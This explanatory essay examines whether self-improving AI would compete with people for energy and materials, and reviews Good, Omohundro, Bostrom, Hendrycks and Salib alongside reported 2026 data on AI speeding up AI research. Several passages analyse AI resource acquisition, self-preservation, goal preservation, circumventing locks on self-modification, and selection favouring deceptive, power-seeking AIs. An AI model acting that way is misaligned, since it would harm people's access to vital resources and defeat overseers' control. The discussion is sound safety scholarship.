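# Self-improving AI and competition with people for energy and materials

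## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI designs a more capable version of itself, or a successor, which then does the same. Scientists have speculated about it since the 1950s, mostly about how fast it would go and whether people could control the outcome. A narrower worry is about the resources it would use. Computer chips are made from refined minerals and run on electricity, and the buildings that house them use land and water, all of which people need too. Some writers therefore argue that an AI that kept improving itself would come to compete with people for things they cannot live without, and that this could happen even if nobody had given it a hostile aim.

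The argument has six premises:

1. Some AIs will be able to improve themselves.
2. Something will push them to do it: their developers' orders, their own reasoning, or competition.
3. The push will not stop at a harmless level.
4. Improvement consumes energy and matter.
5. People need some of the same energy and matter.
6. The AI will value its own use of them above people's use, and will be able to prevail.

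If all six premises are true, people lose energy and matter that they need. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) recommended treating speculative claims this way, because when the premises are explicit, opponents can see exactly what they have to deny and everyone can assess the consequences of denying it.

Each premise can be false even if the others are true. AI research might need something that AIs cannot supply (premise 1). Developers might decide against self-improvement, and the AI might have no reason of its own to pursue it (2). The gains might shrink until they are no longer worth having (3). A better algorithm might get more work out of the same chips and electricity (4), or the AI might run on sunlight in space that nobody else is using (5). Premise 6 combines two claims, and it fails if the AI cares about people or is too weak to get its way.

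The six premises are not independent, since an AI that had already improved itself a long way would also be better placed to prevail. Multiplying their probabilities therefore probably gives too low a figure for the chance that all six are true. If each has an 80% chance, for example, multiplication gives about 26%. If any premise is false, this argument fails, but people could still lose what they need by some other route.

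### The ideas behind the premises

An agent is a system that chooses actions because it expects them to bring about some goal. A chess program that picks the move most likely to win is a simple example. When writers on this subject say that such a system "wants" or "values" something, they mean only that it chooses actions to bring that thing about, whether or not it has feelings.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to another goal. If a chess program's final goal is to win games, and it seeks a faster processor to find better moves, then getting the processor is an instrumental goal.

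A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) suggested that a chess program's utility function could be the total number of games it wins. If one plan gives an even chance of 900 wins or none, and another guarantees 300, their expected utilities are 450 (half of 900) and 300. A maximiser, an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility, would choose the first plan. It would do so even if that plan's expected utility were higher by only a hundredth of a win.

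An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from the ones the people responsible for it intended. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) described a chess robot that counts its wins in an internal register. Its programmers want it to win games, but if they define its goal as making the number in that register as large as possible, the robot can raise the number without playing chess.

The argument depends more heavily on two further ideas, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave their standard names in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. One of Bostrom's examples is a machine whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, so a highly intelligent machine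 could have no sympathy for anyone. The thesis is about what could exist, and Bostrom points out that it does not imply engineers could easily give a machine whichever goal they liked. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe.

This matters for premise 6 only because it removes the objection that an AI clever enough to take what people need would therefore care about them. It gives no reason to think that any particular AI will not care.

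Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals call for the same means. A miser and a philanthropist, for example, both have a use for a million dollars. Bostrom observes that certain things raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, and infers that "these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The words "likely" and "many" allow for exceptions, and the claim does not specify how much of a useful thing an agent will pursue or what it will do to others who hold it.

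### From Good to Bostrom

The idea that machines might improve themselves until they surpass people is older than the field of AI. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that machine thinking, once started, would probably soon outstrip human powers, and he expected machines to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes the passage in a timeline of early arguments. Chalmers traces the scenario further back, to a 1932 science fiction story by John Campbell. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) described the self-improvement loop. People put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" follows. Good thought this could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

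Good's best-known version came six years later. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion", and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make. Chalmers and Omohundro both end the quotation there, but Connolly, Althaus and Skipper show in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* that Good's sentence continues with the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

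Good (1965) began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he predicted one by 2000. His reasoning supports premise 1 and part of premise 3, but he doesn't discuss energy or materials, or why the machine would seek them.

Chalmers restated Good's reasoning as a numbered argument whose conclusion holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. The three kinds are disasters, disinclination and active prevention, and the last two are ways for premise 2 to fail. Chalmers also conceded that the process cannot go on for ever if energy is finite, but he thought it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the physical limit.

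Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, shared Good's early concern about the aims of such machines. In the "Society of Mind" version of an epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, Minsky (1984) wrote that the "ultimate risk" was that people would build goal-achieving programs and program them to make themselves ever more powerful. The slightest careless accident of design could then lead the machines to put their goals ahead of ours. Minsky expected people to be tempted anyway, partly by the power and partly by the chance to avoid working out what they themselves want. Minsky also came up with an often-repeated thought experiment in which a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis (an open problem then, but a theorem since November 2026, proved with AI) takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers.

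Omohundro, whose company was trying to build self-improving software, supplied the link to energy and matter at a conference in San Francisco in September 2007. The argument started from the physical premise that anything an agent does, including thinking, takes space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy that can do work, such as sunlight or electricity. Having more of these helps with almost any goal. From this Omohundro derived four "drives": efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. Omohundro expected any system that acts rationally to improve itself, and treated self-improvement as the starting point rather than as one of the drives. By this reasoning, even a machine built to play chess would try to acquire a spaceship, because most resources are in space.

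*The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* accompanied the talk. A shorter paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), appeared in a conference volume in February 2008 and became the standard reference. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) regrouped the drives as self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement, and listed ways in which a system might get what others hold: trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder. Greater efficiency need not reduce an agent's demand for resources. It lets the agent do more with what it already has, but a maximiser has a use for whatever it saves.

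The Singularity Institute, the nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stated premise 5 outright under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice". It argued that humans need scarce resources to survive and that AIs may have other uses for those resources. It considered this danger more plausible than a rebellion by robots that resent their low status, which it dismissed as science fiction.

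Bostrom's 2012 list has five entries, each of them a thing that agents with very different final goals would have reason to want:

- Self-preservation, because an agent that still exists later can go on working toward its goal.
- Goal-content integrity, which means keeping its present final goals, because a future self with other goals would work for those instead.
- Cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning makes for better decisions.
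- Technological perfection, meaning more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values.
- Resource acquisition, because matter and free energy can serve almost any goal once the technology is good enough.

Omohundro's single drive to self-improvement corresponds roughly to the two entries in the middle of Bostrom's list, on thinking and on technology. Bostrom attaches conditions to both. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need to be clever itself, and if intelligence has drawbacks, the agent may prefer less of it. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

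Bostrom also gave a stark version of premise 6. He argued that a superintelligence that cared only about the decimals of pi might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation yielded the most decimals, but would destroy them once it expected that to yield more. He added in a footnote that people are possible threats to such a machine and certainly physical resources. But he was mainly considering an agent without serious rivals, and he acknowledged that other powerful agents complicate the reasoning in ways that nobody yet fully understands.

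The argument continues to attract new readers and sceptics. The best-known recent work to make a related argument is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Jakub Kraus (2025) gave a verdict on the book in the title of a review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

### Drives and perfection

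The word "drive" is unfortunate because it suggests a feeling such as hunger or an itch. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". An agent need not follow a drive that contradicts its top-level goals, but it forgoes resources or efficiency if it doesn't. Bostrom disliked the term. He noted that nobody would say people have a drive to file tax returns, even though most adults in modern societies file them to avoid trouble that would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

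By this definition, a drive is a default that designers can in principle design against. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists some exceptions that follow from the AI's goal, including an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible and one that aims to be as unintelligent as possible. Neither AI would be very useful, which may be why the serious disagreement is about whether developers can counteract the drives in an AI that is worth building.

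People who write about self-improving AI sometimes refer to a drive toward perfection. The phrase can mean three different things, which support premise 3 to very different degrees.

Self-improvement can mean getting better technology as a means to something else, which Bostrom calls "technological perfection". An agent has to obtain the new technology, learn to use it and fit it in with what it already has, so it has reason to stop when the benefit no longer justifies the effort and resources. Bostrom allows that even a superintelligence with no rivals might leave a technology undeveloped because it foresaw no use for it. But it might not stop early enough to be harmless, since Bostrom thinks that such a superintelligence would find self-replicating spacecraft well worth having.

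Self-improvement can also mean improvement that an agent values for its own sake. *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*, an appendix on Michael Bess's website, describes a robot that rebuilds itself in cycle after cycle until, within weeks, its designers no longer recognise it. It sees no reason to stop, because they built it to regard its own optimisation as a highly worthwhile goal. In this scenario, premise 3 needs almost no further support, because no level of ability is enough for an agent whose goal is to get better. But the scenario depends on somebody giving the machine that final goal, on purpose or by accident, and instrumental convergence gives no reason to think anybody will.

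Finally, it can mean pushing the chance of error in some task toward zero. Bostrom imagines a maximiser whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it cannot be certain that there are 32 or that all of them meet the specification, so it keeps checking and acquires more resources to check with. Suppose that success is worth 1 and the agent is 99.9% sure of it. A check that raises this to 99.99% adds 0.0009 to its expected utility, and the next, to 99.999%, adds 0.00009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so the agent never stops checking, provided that checking does not itself reduce its utility and it has nothing better to do. If each check reduced its utility by even 0.0001, the agent would make the first check and skip the second.

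## Who is pushing AI to improve itself now, and how far has it gone?

Omohundro and Bostrom asked what an AI would want. Whatever the answer, the companies that build AI already give their models the job of improving the next ones. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how the company hands a growing share of its development work to its Claude models. The company wrote that, with enough compute (chips and the electricity to run them), the trend points to an AI that can design its own successor unaided. In July, OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller one and saved researchers several weeks, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026).

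Much of the hurry comes from competition between companies. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of the company's business plan, and that the company is telling investors it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it.

### Which parts of the work AI does

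Developing a better AI model involves choosing a question, writing the code for an experiment, running it, judging the result, and using what worked to train the next model. If AI did all of this, and the new model then took over the work, the process would be recursive self-improvement. Anthropic says it has not reached that point.

AI has gone furthest in writing code. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code, not their quality. In a March poll of 130 of the company's research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, which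 Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high.

How much eight times as much code speeds up research depends on the rest of a researcher's work. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated the effect with a standard formula from economics. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, the researcher becomes about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of eight). But AI tends to write longer code. A rough estimate from an earlier METR trial is that developers wrote 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI. That would cut the eightfold increase to about 4.4, and if AI also speeds up unimportant code the most, researchers become only 1.8 to 2.1 times as productive. Overall progress speeds up less than researchers' productivity because experiments also need chips. One estimate is that if researchers were 2.8 times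 as productive, progress would be about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa's best guess is that researchers become around 2.5 times as productive, though others at METR disagree with the modelling.

AI is also very good at running experiments when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and real training runs should not be expected to speed up nearly as much. The results are more useful for comparing models with each other and with people.

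A more ambitious trial gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between how well the weak supervisor did alone and how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

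AI's ability to choose what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and by April 2026 the figure was 64%. But in another 127 moments, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

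Kirgis and colleagues tested an AI agent's judgement over a whole project. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 to spend on its own running, chips for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions, a method Kirgis and colleagues call shadow evaluation. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

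The agents did all of the engineering without help. They proposed directions close to those the authors had taken, but ruled them out after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, often for the same faults that human reviewers found later, the agents added caveats to their findings and carried on in the same direction. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

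Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were grading and may have preferred their own approach. Anthropic has also released stronger models since. Still, the result agrees with an earlier one. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, January 2026) describes four attempts to have AI produce a research paper from start to finish. Three failed, and the fourth produced a paper that got into a conference that required an AI as first author.

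These failures are compatible with Anthropic's successes, because the speed test and the supervision problem each had a score to raise, whereas an agent in a shadow evaluation had to decide what would count as an answer. Anthropic concedes that Claude still has large gaps in choosing goals, but disputes how much this matters. It argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this well. If so, a few people with good judgement could direct a lot of automated work, and premise 1 might not require AI to be good at original research.

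### How much faster development has become

Between August and October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. Its team had access to internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not have surprised them.

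The public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's models improved on it about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic's progress had also been slow for a period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was. METR had further evidence that it could not publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what the team found most informative, saying the information could help other developers go faster.

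METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. The interviews were less clear-cut. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa points out that an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up can still wait for a training run, and may find nothing.

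A twelvefold gain for staff and a doubling for the company could both be roughly right. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve partly because companies train them with more compute and partly because researchers find better methods. If each supplied half of the old pace and compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast for the total pace to double. Finding methods takes both labour and chips, and if the two matter equally, tripling the pace with the same chips takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates that a doubling takes about four to nine times the labour, and guesses that the figure is nearer ten by now because the easier discoveries have already been made. In Kwa's model, a doubling takes only about 3.5 times the labour, so these figures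 depend heavily on the assumptions used.

Anthropic's July 2026 safety policy sets a threshold for how much AI speeds up the company's progress. As Cotra explains it, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already met the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on what it expected "from future models and our overall rate of progress".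 Zinner also notes that, according to a document dated the day before, Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold.

A doubling in speed becomes an intelligence explosion only if each gain brings the next one sooner. Cotra calculates that extending the present trend, with the gains compounding, leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period, although Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic itself describes a bottleneck in the work that AI does not speed up. If coding is half of a job and AI makes it instantaneous, the job still takes half as long as before. At Anthropic, review became the limit because people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it. The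 company thinks a stall is unlikely but says research judgement, chips or electricity might hold progress back.

For now, AI mostly helps people do AI research, though it shows early signs of working more independently on some parts of model training. This makes premise 1 considerably more plausible than it was when Good wrote, but it is still unclear whether the cycle can run without people.

### Selection

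Competition also pushes AI toward greater capability without anyone having to intend it. A company whose models improve faster attracts more customers, and can spend the revenue on more compute to improve its models again. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls this a flywheel. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If two firms started with equal revenue and grew 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for two years, the faster one would end up with 89% of their combined revenue.

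Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had committed to spend $895.4 billion on compute, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). As the title indicates, the company was willing to give up a profit to get more compute quickly. If one company decided to improve its models more slowly, the competitive pressure would remain, and it would lose customers to companies that improved theirs faster.

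Selection can act on AI systems as well as on firms. People run more copies of the models they find useful, and developers build new models from what worked in old ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experiment included in Kirgis and colleagues' survey of automated AI research, applies selection on purpose. It builds a family tree of coding agents that modify their own code, and it keeps or drops them according to their test scores.

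Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, developed this into a general argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs only variation, some way of passing traits on, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armed forces to favour AIs that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. Over time, the surviving AIs would tend to look after their own interests with little regard for people. This wouldn't require any AI to reason its way to Omohundro's drives, because AIs without such tendencies would become rarer.

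Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has argued in public talks that an AI agent that controls more data centres can learn more. If agents competed for data centres, he says, the greediest would become the smartest.

One reply to Hendrycks is that people do the selecting. Nobody knowingly buys an assistant that works against them, and people bred wolves into dogs by choosing which animals to keep. Developers have more control than breeders did, because they can also train a model to have traits that no customer asked for.

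That reply is partly right, but buyers can only choose by what they notice. If an AI deceives its users and they never find out, the deception doesn't reduce its sales. Buyers also care most about harm to themselves. An agent that secures cheap electricity for its owner by outbidding a nearby town is a good product for its owner, and the town has no say in the purchase. So selection by buyers probably works against AIs that obviously harm their own users, but does much less to protect everyone else.

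Selection also protects people only while they make the choices. At present they decide which experiments count as successes, which model to release and who gets the next data centre. In full recursive self-improvement, an AI would at least decide which experiments count as successes, and Hinton's scenario requires AIs to decide who gets the next data centre too. Selection therefore supports premises 2 and 3 well today, because it favours faster improvement and has no built-in stopping point. It supports premise 6 less strongly, and how strongly depends on how many of these decisions people hand over to AI.

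### Slowing down

People create most of this pressure, so they could also reduce it. Anthropic argues that the world should have the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI, so that safety research and institutions can catch up. It expects that it would slow or pause its own work if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A single company could stop now, but Anthropic thinks this would mainly change who was ahead.

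It is hard to check that everyone has stopped. Countries have managed this with missiles, for example under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but it took decades to build the trust and the inspection systems. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and they use chips with many other uses. An agreement would also have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides.

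Anthropic's threshold is one possible trigger, but it includes only the acceleration that comes from AI. In Kwa's example, a company's compute grows eightfold in two years while its researchers become 3.5 times as productive. Its progress would be about five times as fast as before, but it would only just have reached a threshold of two.

A better trigger would not remove the reason to race. If every company would rather lead than see all of them pause, each has an incentive to cheat, and an agreement needs penalties as well as inspections. If companies prefer a general pause, as Anthropic's statement implies it does, each mainly needs to be sure that the others will pause too, and reliable verification could be enough. Their conduct so far doesn't show which is true. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that on 12 September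 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. METR was then collecting the data that showed Anthropic speeding up. Anthropic let METR investigate, which it didn't need to do to compete, but withheld most of the best evidence so that its competitors could not use it. Inspectors of a pause would have to overcome the same concern about helping competitors.

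## Would an AI choose to improve itself?

Developers and competitors push AI toward greater capability. Omohundro argued that an AI would also try to improve itself, even if nobody had told it to. An agent chooses actions for their effect on its goal. Most actions have that effect once, but a change to the agent's own software or hardware affects everything it does afterwards. Omohundro told an AI conference in 2008 that an agent that finds a way to learn faster will have "better performance forever". The reasoning doesn't depend on the particular goal, so it should apply to almost any goal that takes a long time to pursue.

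Omohundro doubted that designers could prevent an AI from improving itself. If they locked it out of its own code, it would treat the lock as a problem to solve. If they made it averse to changing its code, it could build another program to do the calculations it couldn't do itself. But this workaround succeeds only because the aversion is narrow. An AI that objected to becoming more capable, and not just to editing its code, would have no reason to look for a workaround.

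Hibbard (2015) argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that self-improvement should be treated as an action rather than a drive or a goal. An agent acts when it expects to gain, so whether it improves itself depends on the resources an upgrade requires, how much the upgrade helps, and how long the agent has to benefit from it.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent makes 1 unit per period and wants to make as many as it can in 100 periods. An upgrade takes 10 periods, during which the agent makes nothing, and permanently doubles its output. With no upgrades, it makes 100 units. With one, it makes 2 units a period for 90 periods, or 180. Ten upgrades would leave no time to make anything. The most it can make is 5,120 units, with either eight upgrades (20 periods at 256 units each) or nine (10 periods at 512).

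These enormous gains come from assuming that upgrades never get harder. If each upgrade takes twice as long as the last (10 periods, then 20, then 40), the best choice is to make two, which yields 280 units. A third reduces the total to 240. If every upgrade takes 10 periods but raises output by only a tenth, even one is a mistake, because the remaining 90 periods at 1.1 units each produce 99 units, compared with 100 for no upgrades.

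A short deadline also removes the incentive to upgrade. With only 15 periods, the agent makes 15 units if it starts work immediately and 10 if it upgrades first. Even an upgrade that doubles output increases the total only if the agent has more than 20 periods left. An agent therefore has a strong incentive to improve itself when it has a long time left to work and the upgrade brings good returns.

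Preferring early results has much the same effect as a deadline. Suppose the agent has unlimited time but values each period's output 10% less than the previous period's. Putting off work for 10 periods to upgrade reduces its value to about 35% of what it was. Doubling the output brings that back to only 70%, so the agent never upgrades. If it values each period's output only 5% less, a doubling more than makes up for the delay. But the same is true of every later doubling, so one more upgrade always looks better than starting work, and the agent never makes anything.

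Even with 100 periods, the agent that makes the most units makes none in the first 80 or 90. *Prediction*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, argues that a real AI would behave in much the same way. The post imagines a superintelligence that wants to fill the universe with squiggles, a stand-in for any worthless object. It could start turning the Earth into squiggles at once, but if it were cleverer, it would find a better plan and be safer from any rival superintelligence. So it would improve its own intelligence first, perhaps for millions of years, and cover the Earth with computers in the process.

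Readers of the post raised two doubts. The first was that an AI that discounts the future might not wait so long. The reply was that the universe is so much bigger than the Earth that even a steep discount allows a long delay. The second was that some things are impossible at any level of intelligence, such as beating a chess master after giving up a large enough handicap. This doubt is more serious, because the post assumes that extra intelligence keeps bringing benefits. If upgrades get harder, as they did in the 10, 20, 40 example, improving first is still the right choice, but the period of improvement may be short.

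### Improvement for its own sake

The agent described so far improves itself to make more of something else. The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, also improves itself to serve a goal, though it may look as if it does so for its own sake. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes it as an agent that can rewrite any part of its own code at any step, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected future utility. It must therefore reject improvements that would work but have no proof. Nobody has built a full version. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the experiment with a family tree of coding agents, relies on test scores instead of proofs.

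A Gödel machine rewrites itself only to get more of what its utility function rewards, not for the sake of improvement. Its designers write that function. If they gave it a job that ended after 15 periods, and it could work out the costs in the example above, it would not rewrite itself.

The philosopher Nick Land thinks intelligence has an aim of its own. *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes his essay "Against Orthogonality", where he points out that even defenders of the orthogonality thesis accept Omohundro's drives. Land treats these drives as values that belong to intelligence itself, and the pursuit of more intelligence as the greatest of them. On this view, an AI that seeks intelligence for its own sake will outcompete an AI with any other aim.

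*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 restatement of Land's view, suggests how this might happen. An AI that wants paper clips has to keep its idea of a paper clip intact while its understanding of physics changes. It also has to keep wanting them after learning that the goal was an accident of training, and reject changes to itself that would make it more competitive. This takes effort, which a rival that wants only intelligence can spend on becoming more intelligent. The essay accepts that a superintelligent paper-clip maker could exist, and it does not predict that the AIs that win out will be kind to people.

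Defenders of orthogonality can reply that their thesis is about which minds are possible, so a forecast about which minds will win does not refute it. They can add that an agent need not value intelligence for its own sake to pursue it. In the worked example, an agent that wants units and an agent that wants only to improve act identically for the first 80 periods. Keeping a goal intact may put an agent at a disadvantage, but Land's defenders have not shown that the disadvantage is large enough to decide a competition.

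The most intelligent agents might not win. One reader of *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* pointed out that ants flourish without being clever, and suggested that huge numbers of simple agents that copy themselves using few resources could beat a few brilliant ones. According to the essay, the strongest objection to its argument is that an AI with a trivial goal might get ahead early and eliminate its rivals, ending the competition. Its answer is that staying in control would demand ever more intelligence, but that only gives the AI a reason to use intelligence, not to value it for its own sake.

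Land's claim matters most when further self-improvement would no longer help an AI make more units. An AI that wants units then goes back to making them, while one that wants intelligence keeps improving itself for as long as it can gain any more.

### Why an AI might refuse

Omohundro noticed that self-improvement is also dangerous for the AI that attempts it, because mistakes last as long as improvements. If an AI accidentally altered its goals slightly, it would act badly by its present standards for the rest of its existence. He concluded that an AI would study itself carefully before changing anything. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Salib (2024) concludes that an AI would probably not improve itself at all until it had solved this problem.

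Salib applies the standard case for fearing AI to AIs themselves. That case combines the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence with the claim that nobody knows how to make sure an AI has the right goal. If all this is true, an AI that builds a more capable AI faces the same danger as the people who built the first AI.

Suppose an AI that makes paper clips, AI1, is considering whether to build a more capable AI, AI2. If AI1 builds AI2 to collect steel, AI2 may start by dismantling the hardware that AI1 runs on. Giving AI2 the same goal as AI1 may not prevent this. If AI1's programmers reward it only for paper clips it makes itself, an AI2 with a copy of that rule gets credit only for its own paper clips, so it still has a reason to take AI1's steel.

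AI1 could avoid this rivalry by having both AIs work toward a single shared objective, or by retraining itself, so that AI1 turns into AI2. Salib thinks AI1 would still be in danger because of goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns to pursue something that accompanied reward during training but that its trainers did not intend. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were always scarcer than chests during training. When the researchers later supplied twice as many keys as chests, the AI collected every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half the keys.

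Similarly, AI1 may have learned to value bending metal into paper clips. AI2, trained on the same objective, might discover that casting is quicker and learn to value that instead. AI2 is an improvement by the programmers' measure, but by AI1's standards it wastes metal that AI1 could have bent. AI1 also can't easily copy its real goals into another system, because training has spread them across billions of numbers that AI1 would first have to learn to read.

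The remaining forms of improvement involve no new training. AI1 could make exact copies of itself, but if its goal is to be the one bending metal, every copy would compete with it. It could also run its existing program on faster hardware. Salib concedes that this is relatively low-risk, though AI1 might need to build a chip factory, which would make people more likely to notice, and a mind that ran much faster might develop different priorities.

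This concession matters for an argument about energy and materials because getting more and faster chips is the kind of improvement that uses both most directly. An AI trying to keep its goals unchanged would have an extra reason to prefer that kind of improvement.

### Three abilities

Fear of a successor stops an AI from improving itself only if the AI recognises the danger and cannot remove it. Salib therefore considers the order in which an AI might acquire three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning a successor (making sure it has the intended goals). In three of the six possible orders, the AI can align a successor before it recognises the risk, so it never has a reason to pause. In the other three, it recognises the risk before it can align a successor, so it holds off until it can.

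Salib expects an AI to recognise the risk first, then become able to improve itself, and learn to align successors last, because each is harder than the one before. Most people can follow the argument that AI might be dangerous, few can build a better AI than the best existing ones, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI that sets out to improve itself must already understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might find unexpected ways of pursuing them, which is most of what it needs to recognise the risk. Salib adds that if alignment turned out to be the easiest of the three, people would probably solve it soon too, which would be good news.

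Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off temporarily once AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". Progress has not levelled off yet. At Anthropic it has sped up, and METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI. This is a weak test of the prediction, since the AIs did not make the decisions. But it suggests that AI can become very useful for building better AI before its own views on doing so have any influence.

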